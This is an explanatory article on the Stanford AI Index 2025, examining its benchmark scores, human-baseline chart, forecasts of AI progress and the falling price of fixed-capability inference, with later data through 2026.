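# The Stanford AI Index 2025: benchmark saturation, falling inference prices and narrowing model gaps

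## What the 2025 AI Index is and where its numbers come from

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual compilation of data about artificial intelligence. A steering committee with members from universities and companies directs it. Its chapters cover topics such as research output, technical performance, investment, legislation, education and public opinion. The 2025 Index, the eighth edition, came out in April 2025, and the 2026 Index followed a year later.

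In December 2014 Stanford launched the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes it as a century-long periodic assessment of the field and its influence on society. The Index began within AI100 in 2017 as a more numerical companion. MIT IDE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, announced it that year as a non-profit effort to "track, collate, distill and visualize" data on AI. The early steering committee included Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Yoav Shoham of Stanford. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) lists Shoham as founding director. New editions have appeared almost every year since 2017. The list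 of past editions on the web page for Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) has none for 2020, so the eighth edition came out in the project's ninth year.

Perrault was still there in 2025, when he and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California signed the opening message of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) as co-directors, although the committee page lists him as chair and her as chair-elect. Clark, by then at Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google were also on the committee, so people from two of the companies whose models the Index compares helped oversee it.

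The Index team mostly compiles other people's measurements. Contributors to the 2025 edition include the research group Epoch AI, the consultancy McKinsey, and LinkedIn and GitHub, which supplied data from their own platforms. The team chooses which benchmarks to show and how to put them on one scale, but it does not test the models itself, so its figures are only as reliable as its sources. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) notes in its introduction that much of the field's data comes from organizations with a stake in the technology's success.

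### Terms and benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Changes in score are given in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 60% is 20 points, although the relative gain is 50%. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones.

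Developers train a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of text or other data. Stanford HAI publishes an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, cost $79 million. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question. Users pay for it by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word, and the inference price is given in US dollars per million tokens. The 2025 AI Index is referring to inference when it describes AI as becoming cheaper. The cost of training leading models rose over the same years.

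Parameters are also called weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, and run or modify the model without asking its developer. The developer of a closed model withholds the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 through a programming interface, but Google kept its closed medical model, Med-Gemini, entirely to itself. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, as Stanford HAI points out in a footnote, because developers who release weights often withhold the training data or the code.

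Six benchmarks carry most of what the 2025 Index has on the capability of language models:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects across the humanities, the social sciences and the natural sciences.
- MATH consists of 12,500 mathematics problems at the level of student competitions.
- HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI researchers wrote by hand.
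- GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of a 448-question multiple-choice test in subjects such as biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answers away.
- MMMU has about 11,500 college-level questions that combine text with charts, maps, chemical structures and other images.
- SWE-bench confronts a system with 2,294 real software problems from public Python projects; the Index team charts scores on "Verified", a subset that human annotators filtered.

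MMLU, MATH and HumanEval date from 2020 and 2021. By early 2025 the top HumanEval score was 100%, so that benchmark was fully saturated. Researchers introduced GPQA, MMMU and SWE-bench in 2023 as harder replacements, and the claim that AI "masters new benchmarks faster than ever" is about these newer tests.

### Three streams of data

For benchmark scores, the team consulted leaderboards (public rankings of models on a given test), repositories such as Papers With Code, and companies' own papers, blog posts and product launches. Stanford HAI says the team assumes "that the scores reported by companies are accurate and factual."

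The appendix lists a source for each benchmark, so readers can check how much each score depends on this assumption. The MMLU and HumanEval scores come from Papers With Code, and the MMMU scores come from that benchmark's own leaderboard. The GPQA Diamond record of 87.7% comes from a video in which OpenAI presented its o3 model. o3 also holds the SWE-bench record of 71.7%, for which the chart credits both OpenAI and the leaderboard. At the time, only researchers and developers in OpenAI's safety-testing programme had access to o3, so hardly anyone outside the company could have repeated these two tests. The top MATH score, 97.9%, comes from OpenAI's launch of a smaller model, o3-mini.

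The scores may still be accurate, but Stanford HAI notes that the MMLU scores developers publish sometimes differ by as much as five percentage points from those that academic researchers later obtain. An error of five points would be larger than OpenAI's o1-preview's lead over the human baseline on MMLU, which was 2.5 points (92.3% against 89.8%), but small compared with the rise of 48.9 points in one year on GPQA Diamond. Relying on developers' scores is therefore fairly safe for large changes and risky for small leads. Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, said in Tech Brew's *Here are 3 big takeaways from Stanford’s AI Index report* that the companies are "grading their own homework" and that no third party vets their claims.

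Price data came from Epoch AI and from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks what models cost and how well they perform. Prices are in one way more reliable than scores, because a developer has to honour the price it posts. But Epoch AI's price database is proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to reproduce the work exactly. The headline figure is a fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a set benchmark score. Calculating it requires knowing which models reach that score, so it also depends on the benchmark data and shares their weaknesses.

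The remaining data are user votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS launched in 2023. Users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer, and the site uses these choices to compute an Arena rating for each model. According to Stanford HAI, the site had collected more than a million votes by early 2025. The ratings do not depend on developers reporting their own scores, but they measure user preference rather than correctness, which MATH and GPQA Diamond measure.

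Each of the three headline findings draws mainly on one of these streams.

| Finding in the 2025 Index | Figures | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems quickly mastered new benchmarks | Top scores rose in a year by 18.8 points on MMMU, 48.9 on GPQA Diamond and 67.3 on SWE-bench | Leaderboards, papers, company announcements |
| The price of a fixed level of capability collapsed | For the level of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, from $20.00 per million tokens (November 2022) to $0.07 (October 2024) | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis |
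| Chinese and open-weight models nearly caught up | Between early 2024 and February 2025, the US lead over China in Arena ratings fell from 9.26% to 1.70%, and the closed lead over open-weight from 8.04% to 1.70% | Chatbot Arena votes |

Stanford HAI gives inconsistent dates for the benchmark scores. It states in one footnote that the chapter's benchmark data was collected in early January 2025, but in the chapter's body and the appendix it describes the scores as "current as of mid-February 2025." The later date must be right for at least some of the scores, because OpenAI released o3-mini, the holder of the MATH record, at the end of January. Other entries, including the MMMU record, are labeled "as of January 2025." Most likely the team gathered the scores in early January and then updated some of them.

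The six-week gap doesn't matter for most purposes, but it means that a chart ending in 2024 may not show where things stood on December 31, 2024. On MATH, for example, the full version of o1, which OpenAI released that December, scored 94.8%, about three points below the state-of-the-art figure in the 2025 Index.

### The human-baseline chart

Near the start of the technical chapter stands a chart that journalists and policymakers are likely to remember. It tracks eight benchmarks from 2012 to 2024, each as a line that climbs towards or past a horizontal mark for human performance. (The accompanying text has the eight benchmarks covering 11 tasks, with one benchmark per task, which cannot both be true.) To put such different tests on one scale, the team took the best model's score in each year and divided it by the human baseline:

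relative performance = best model score ÷ human baseline × 100%

The best MMMU score of 2024 was o1's 78.2%, and the human baseline was 82.6%. Dividing the one by the other gives 0.947, so the line for MMMU ends at about 95%, just under the human mark. On GPQA Diamond, o3's 87.7% over a baseline of 81.2% gives 1.08, and the line ends at about 108%. (The text has 81.3% for the same baseline, which makes no visible difference.)

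o3's value of 108% means that it answered 6.5 more questions in every hundred correctly than the experts who validated the test, not that it is 8% more capable than a scientist. The highest value a line can reach depends on the human baseline. A perfect score would appear as 123% on GPQA Diamond but only 111% on MMLU, where the human baseline is higher, so the lines for two equally saturated benchmarks flatten out at different heights.

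The distortion is worse at the bottom of the scale. In 2019 an early language model, RoBERTa, scored 27.9% on MMLU, only 2.9 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The chart divides that score by the human score of 89.8%, which puts RoBERTa at 31% of human performance.

The human baseline also differs between tests. For GPQA Diamond it comes from expert validators. For MMMU the team used the "medium" of several expert baselines, and using the "high" one would have put o1 further behind. The same height on the chart therefore represents different kinds of human threshold. The chart is a reasonable guide to how fast systems improved on a given test, but it doesn't reliably show whether they are further along in science than in mathematics. HAI kept the method for the 2026 Index.

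### What it takes to grade a forecast

Data of this kind can be used to check earlier predictions about AI, provided the predictions are specific. A prediction must state a quantity, such as the top score on a named benchmark, the value it will reach, and the date by which it will do so. The forecaster and the critic must also accept the same source for the measurement. "AI will soon match experts" can't be checked because it gives no measurable quantity, date or agreed source.

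The 2025 Index contains one prediction that comes close to being a testable forecast. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,700 very hard questions across dozens of subjects. In early 2025, the best model its creators had tested, o1, answered 8.8% of them correctly. According to Stanford HAI, the creators speculated that performance could exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The prediction gives a quantity and a date, but it doesn't specify a source for the score or whether models may use web search or other tools. It is also hard to prove wrong, because "could" has no probability attached. The 2026 Index reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year, which, counted from 8.8%, would put the best model near 39%, short of the predicted 50%. Using another source with different rules about tools might lead to a different conclusion.

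The Index can mainly supply the quantity to be predicted and a public record of its value. Anyone can look up the benchmark definitions, the appendix lists the origin of each score, and HAI posts the data behind its charts online. The Index is weaker on dates because it offers only one snapshot a year, with the uncertainty of several weeks described above, so a prediction with a July deadline needs another record. It also keeps no systematic register of forecasts, so anyone who wants to grade them has to collect them elsewhere.

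The AI Index works as an agreed source only if the parties also name the edition. The 2025 Index put the best American model 1.70% ahead of the best Chinese one in Arena ratings for February 2025. The 2026 Index put the lead for the same month at 0.4%, using a version of the ranking that adjusts for the style of the answers. A forecaster who had bet on a gap of less than 1% would have lost under the 2025 edition but won under the 2026 one.

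## How fast new benchmarks were mastered, and what forecasters had expected

The claim that AI "masters new benchmarks faster than ever" comes from comparing the best scores of late 2023 with those of early 2025 on three then-new tests. The last column below divides each gain by the points still missing at the start. The other figures come from Stanford HAI.

| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2023 | Best score, early 2025 | Gain in points | Human baseline | Share of earlier errors removed |
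|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% (o1) | 18.8 | 82.6% | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% (o3) | 48.9 | 81.2% | 80% |
| SWE-bench | 4.4% | 71.7% (o3) | 67.3 | none given | 70% |

SWE-bench had the largest gain in points, partly because scores started near zero and had the most room to rise. The share of errors removed was largest on GPQA Diamond, the only one of the three on which a model had passed the human baseline. On MMMU, o1 was still 4.4 points short of that baseline. None of the three was saturated. Even o3 left 28% of SWE-bench problems unsolved, so a better model could still have scored clearly higher.

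Models took longer to master older tests. The best score on MATH was 6.9% in 2021, and models passed the 90% human baseline only in late 2024, then reached 97.9% in January 2025. MMLU scores rose from 27.9% for a 2019 model to 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, then gained only 5.9 points in the next 18 months. On GPQA Diamond, models first beat the baseline about 13 months after the test was published.

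"Faster than ever" accurately describes that waiting time, but it less clearly describes the pace within a year. Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record to 50.3% in June 2022, a gain of 43 points in little more than a year, which is close to the gain on GPQA Diamond. Models were also much stronger by the time the later tests were released. A low starting score can be partly a result of a test's design, since Humanity's Last Exam excluded any question that an existing model could answer.

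### Announced scores and released models

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, four months after announcing its record scores, it published lower scores of 83.3% on GPQA Diamond and 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The gains are still large with these scores, but the lead over human experts on GPQA Diamond shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 2.1.

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 2.1-point lead is about four answers. That could be luck, because the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.7 points for the released o3. The comparison also depends on which experts are tested. The people with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited for its own comparison scored 69.7%, and o1 had already beaten them with 77.3%.

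The chapter's highlights understate progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. They give AI systems' score as 2%, as does the web summary, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), but the body of the chapter reports 25.2% for OpenAI's o3. The 2% was the best result among six models that Epoch AI tested for the benchmark's launch in November 2024. OpenAI announced o3's score a month later.

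Epoch AI then tested the released o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI may have given its preview version more computing time per problem, and the problem sets may have differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a 180-problem version from November 2024 and a 290-problem version from February 2025. OpenAI also had a stake in the test because it supports the project financially, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* discloses.

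Such gaps persist. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used its standard harness, the software that wraps around a model and lets it keep notes.

The main problem with the SWE-bench comparison is that the two scores come from different harnesses, the software through which a model works on the problems. The Verified subset dates from August 2024, so nobody could have reported the 4.4% score in 2023. It matches an entry that the leaderboard's maintainers added later for Anthropic's Claude 2, so both scores use the same problems. But Claude 2 got files selected by a search program and wrote its fix in one attempt, whereas the systems of late 2024 were agents that could look through the code, run it and try again.

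So the 67-point rise reflects changes in both models and agent software. Results on another subset, Lite, give a rough idea of the software's effect. Four agent programs using the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 40.7% and 44.7% on it. The spread is small, but all four were mature agents, and moving from one-pass answers to agents probably raised scores much more. Without o3, the rise would still have been 60 points, because the next-best system on Verified scored 64.6%.

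### Contamination and faulty questions

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Stanford HAI cites a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination in many models' results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. SWE-bench is open to contamination because its problems and their real fixes come from public code. Some test makers reduce this risk by keeping their questions private or replacing them regularly, although private tests are harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

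BetterBench, a 2024 audit by Anka Reuel and colleagues, examined 24 prominent benchmarks. Fourteen did not report statistical significance, and 17 had no scripts for replicating the results. MMLU scored badly and GPQA much better. The Index's chart of the audit omits MMMU and SWE-bench, so it lends support to only one of the three headline tests, GPQA.

Benchmarks can also contain wrong answer keys. Stanford HAI's 2026 Index gives invalid-question rates from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K. The higher figure can hardly be the share of all GSM8K questions that are faulty, because several models score around 96% on that test. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the proportion of true hits among the 50 items that a method flags as most suspicious. The headline about "error rates up to 42%" is therefore not a reliable guide to how many questions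 are faulty.

The figure for MMLU is more modest. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the questions, and it is a minimum because they would have missed any wrong key that nobody disputed. A 1% error rate matters little when scores rise by 64 points, but it is a large part of any difference between two models that both score above 90%.

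### What happened to the harder tests

FrontierMath's creators hoped it would challenge AI for years, but it lasted 22 months. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's top level, which consists of research-level problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported on September 12 that the model had solved the last unsolved problem. AI had then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

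Before that, Epoch AI had to repair the test. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI's changelog lists 135 corrections and 12 removals, or 147 of the original 350 problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. That tier now has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means 42 right answers. Even a perfect mathematician would have scored poorly on the old version, so some of the rise in scores in 2026 must come from the repairs.

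The 2026 Index gives raw SWE-bench Verified scores of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests the benchmark was not yet saturated. The same chapter describes performance as rising from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but those figures appear beside the chart that scales scores to a human baseline, so they may be relative to that baseline.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and judged that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A system that solved every problem except those 82 would score 84%, yet two months later Anthropic announced about 94% for Claude Mythos Preview. To score that high, a model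 must either guess what faulty tests demand or remember the answers, and the benchmark was meant to measure neither.

Researchers have responded with tests that are closer to real mathematical work. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known but short solutions. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 68 problems that nobody had solved and required a computer-checkable proof or disproof, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the four other systems solved none.

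### Grading the forecasts

Three sets of forecasts specify a benchmark, a value and a date. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the earliest from professional forecasters in 2021. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam made theirs in January 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including those he had made as a member of a forecasting panel.

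| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 (same) | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2025 (same) | 2021 | 52% | 97.9% by January 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 (its creators) | 2025 | "could" exceed 50% | 37.5% without tools |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
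| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 2025 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |

Steinhardt's forecasters had MATH reaching in four years roughly what it reached in one. Steinhardt had thought their numbers surprisingly fast.

"Humanity's Last Exam" suggested that models could plausibly score above 50% on its benchmark by the end of 2025. xAI announced a score of 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, but the model used web search and other tools, and the score covered only the questions without images. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%. The first model to clearly pass 50% without tools seems to have been Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 57% in April 2026, a few months later than forecast.

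Part of Todd's error on FrontierMath comes from repairs to the benchmark, since the version he made his forecast for in 2025 had many faulty problems on which a correct answer earned nothing. But the best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025, before the repaired version existed, so his forecast was too low even without the repairs. Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace between the old one and the new one. He also estimated gains in percentage points, although scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at both ends and steeply in the middle.

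A better scale for such a curve is the log-odds of a score *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20. MATH gained 2.6 between 2021 and June 2022, slightly more than the 2.4 that GPQA Diamond gained in the year the 2025 Index highlights. A forecaster who extends a line in percentage points from a low score will nearly always underestimate how fast scores rise.

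In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records, mostly on geopolitical questions) for probabilities as well as scores. The institute's later accuracy review found that superforecasters had given a probability of 9.3% to the progress that occurred on MATH and 7.2% to that on MMLU, while AI specialists had given 21.4% and 25%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI specialists had put it at 8.6%. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

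Several misses in the same direction suggest a bias in a way that a single miss does not, but these six are not independent. Nearly all the questions concern mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on millions of such checks. One advance in training can make all the forecasts too low at once, so the six misses may be no stronger evidence of bias than one or two independent misses would be.

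Todd finds that the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated the pace of progress, and that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### From benchmark scores to dates for general AI

A "timeline" in this field is a forecast of when AI will match people across most intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI. No benchmark in the 2025 Index measures that. A beaten forecast bears on the date only through a further judgement, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

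new odds = old odds × (probability of the score if AGI is near ÷ probability of the score if AGI is far)

Most of the argument about AGI timelines is about how much more likely the surprising scores are if AGI is near than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. If the scores are twice as likely in a world where AGI is near, the chance rises to 40%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, because developers would have mastered these tests either way, it rises to 29%.

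The best reason for a high ratio is that skill at benchmark problems carried over to new mathematics. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having original insights, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for this was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd also writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results remove the main support for late AGI forecasts that were based on the belief that AI could pass exams but not discover anything.

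AI also progressed faster than expected on longer tasks, which are more relevant evidence than an exam score. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that length in April.

But success remains very uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 Index, people could tell the time from an analog clock in 90.1% of cases but the best model managed it in only 50.1%, and robots completed 12% of real household tasks. Those figures are months old and will have improved, but they came from the same period in which models were winning mathematics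 medals.

AI's success rate on open problems is hard to measure. Adamczewski and Bloom take up a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems AI attempted or at what cost. Their own result, two of 68 problems solved, counts the failures, but they had a tight budget, so it probably understates what a company can do with far more computing power.

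The tournament's review found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term risks, including those from AI. A good record of forecasting MATH scores is therefore not yet a reason to prefer someone's date for AGI. The benchmark results still justify shortening timelines somewhat, especially for people who had expected mathematics and programming to remain beyond AI for decades. People who expected the delay to come from physical work, unreliable agents or slow adoption by businesses have learned much less from these scores.

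## How the price of a fixed level of capability fell, and what that says about cost forecasts

Benchmark scores don't reflect what the answers cost. A developer can often raise a score by letting a model work longer on each question, but this costs more. For the second headline finding of the 2025 Index, Stanford HAI and Epoch AI tracked how the price of reaching a fixed score changed over time.

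Epoch AI begins with a score on one benchmark, such as the 64.8% that GPT-3.5 reached on MMLU. It lines up all the models that scored at least that much by release date and keeps each one that undercut every earlier one. A later price cut on the same model counts as a new release. Providers charge separately for input (the text a user sends) and output (the text a model writes), so Epoch AI combines the two in a weighted average:

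price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at its launch in May 2024, so Epoch AI counts it at $7.50 per million tokens. Epoch AI then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the prices over time, and the slope gives the yearly fall. It repeats this for each score that was a record when a model first reached it, provided at least four prices are available. This gives 21 trends on six measures, including the Arena rating. The falls range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

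| Level of capability | First price | Last price | Total fall | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% on HumanEval | $3.25 (June 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 27-fold | 9-fold |
| 64.8% on MMLU | $20.00 (November 2022) | $0.07 (October 2024) | 286-fold | 16-fold |
| 33% on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 313-fold | 40-fold |
| 53% on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 63-fold | about 900-fold |

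The 900-fold annual drop is an extrapolation from the last row, where the price fell 63-fold in seven months across four models and the fitted line extends that pace to twelve months. No price in the data fell 900-fold within a year. The trends also share many models. Microsoft's Phi 4, a small open-weight model, supplies the final price in nine of the 21 trends, so if its benchmark scores overstate its capability, all nine are too steep.

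When Epoch AI excluded prices from before 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. It took this as a sign that the decline had sped up. The shorter window probably explains some of the increase, because prices tend to fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of capability. But the rates also rose for levels that models had reached before 2024, which is better evidence of a real acceleration.

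### The 280-fold figure and its dates

Stanford HAI describes the MMLU case as a "more than 280-fold reduction in approximately 18 months." The price did fall 286-fold, from $20.00 to $0.07, but over 22 months. Epoch AI dates the first price to November 30, 2022 and the last, for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, to October 3, 2024. That is a fall of about 21-fold a year, half the 43-fold annual rate that an 18-month period would imply.

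The fall was also uneven. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, three months after the starting date, at $2.00, a tenth of the earlier price. From then to October 2024 the price fell another 29-fold, or a little over 8-fold a year. The fitted rate of 16-fold a year is lower than 21-fold because the fitted line starts at about $10, half of GPT-3.5's actual price.

But the method may also understate the fall in price. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored 75% on MMLU, ten points above the 64.8% threshold, so buyers in 2024 got a better model as well as a cheaper one. A model that only just reached the threshold might have cost even less.

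Stanford HAI's second example also has a problem with its dates. Stanford HAI reports that the price of scoring above 50% on GPQA fell from $15 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December 2024, when Phi 4 came out. In Epoch AI's table, $15 is the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 50% in November 2023. By May 2024, GPT-4o was available at $7.50. The Index team may have used GPT-4o's output price of $15 instead of the average. With Epoch AI's dates, the price fell 125-fold in 13 months, or about 80-fold a year. With the printed dates, the yearly rate would be nearly 4,000-fold, far outside the range Stanford HAI gives in the next sentence.

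### Why prices fell

Cheaper hardware explains little of the price drop. Stanford HAI reports that the cost of hardware with a fixed level of performance falls by 30% a year. Over 22 months, that lowers the cost by a factor of about 1.9, which leaves a factor of roughly 150 to explain.

The 30% figure is based on arithmetic operations, so it may understate how much newer chips improve inference, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in total capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. Even so, an extra factor of two would not change the conclusion much.

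Smaller models probably matter more. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, so a model that small is much cheaper to run. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 had the same 175 billion parameters as GPT-3, the step down to an 8-billion-parameter model like Flash-8B would alone account for a factor of about 22, and hardware and size together for about 42. The remaining factor of seven would have to come from better software for running models, lower profit margins or other causes.

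Small models became this good partly because developers trained them for longer. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an estimated 374 billion tokens, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama models on about 15 trillion. Training a small model past the usual stopping point adds a one-time cost but saves money on every later answer, so inference prices fell partly because developers shifted costs to training.

Epoch AI did not try to measure the causes, and it found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had played a part. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *The Price of Progress*. They reasoned that anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On that reasoning, the price trend for open-weight models reflects technology alone, and any faster fall among closed models reflects competition. They divided the open-weight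 trend by the hardware trend and attributed the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to what they call algorithmic progress, which covers better training data, smaller models and more efficient designs.

Of these factors, only the hardware trend is measured directly. The 3-fold figure is calculated by dividing out the other factors, so it includes any error in those numbers. The estimate for competition assumes that hosts of open-weight models sell near cost, but some may be selling at a loss to win customers. If so, investors are subsidizing part of the price decline, and that part could reverse.

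### Cost per token and cost per task

The most serious objection to the 280-fold figure as a measure of what AI costs to use is that it covers only the price per token. The cost of a task is that price multiplied by the number of tokens used. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and agents may call a model hundreds of times to finish one job. If the token price falls 10-fold while the tokens per task rise 20-fold, the cost of the task doubles.

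Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price trends for this reason. That keeps the comparison fair, but it means the Index's two best-known findings describe different models. The record scores on GPQA Diamond (87.7%) and SWE-bench came from o3, a reasoning model, while the price declines, including a 900-fold drop, come from models that answer directly.

Token prices don't account for how many tokens a model uses, so Epoch AI also calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark for six trends. These costs fell about as fast as token prices. The largest difference was for models matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 200-fold a year and the token price fell 400-fold. This answers the objection for models up to early 2025 that don't reason at length, but the objection was weakest for those models.

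Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and covered April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was similar but rested on only 19 models. For all models together, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. The rate also varied widely with the score, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of GPQA scores to 31-fold for the highest.

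Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, updated Epoch AI's own estimate using cost per question instead of price per token. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the annual fall at 7-fold to 10-fold for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a newly reached level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

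Estimates for programming vary more. A LessWrong post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, fitted costs on the programming benchmark Aider Polyglot in three ways and got halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months. Because halvings compound, these correspond to yearly falls of about 31-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold. The statistical method can evidently matter more than the data when the record is short.

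The lowest estimate comes from an economist's price index in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. The paper estimates that, across the whole market, the price of a token from models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), which is less than 2-fold a year. The list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

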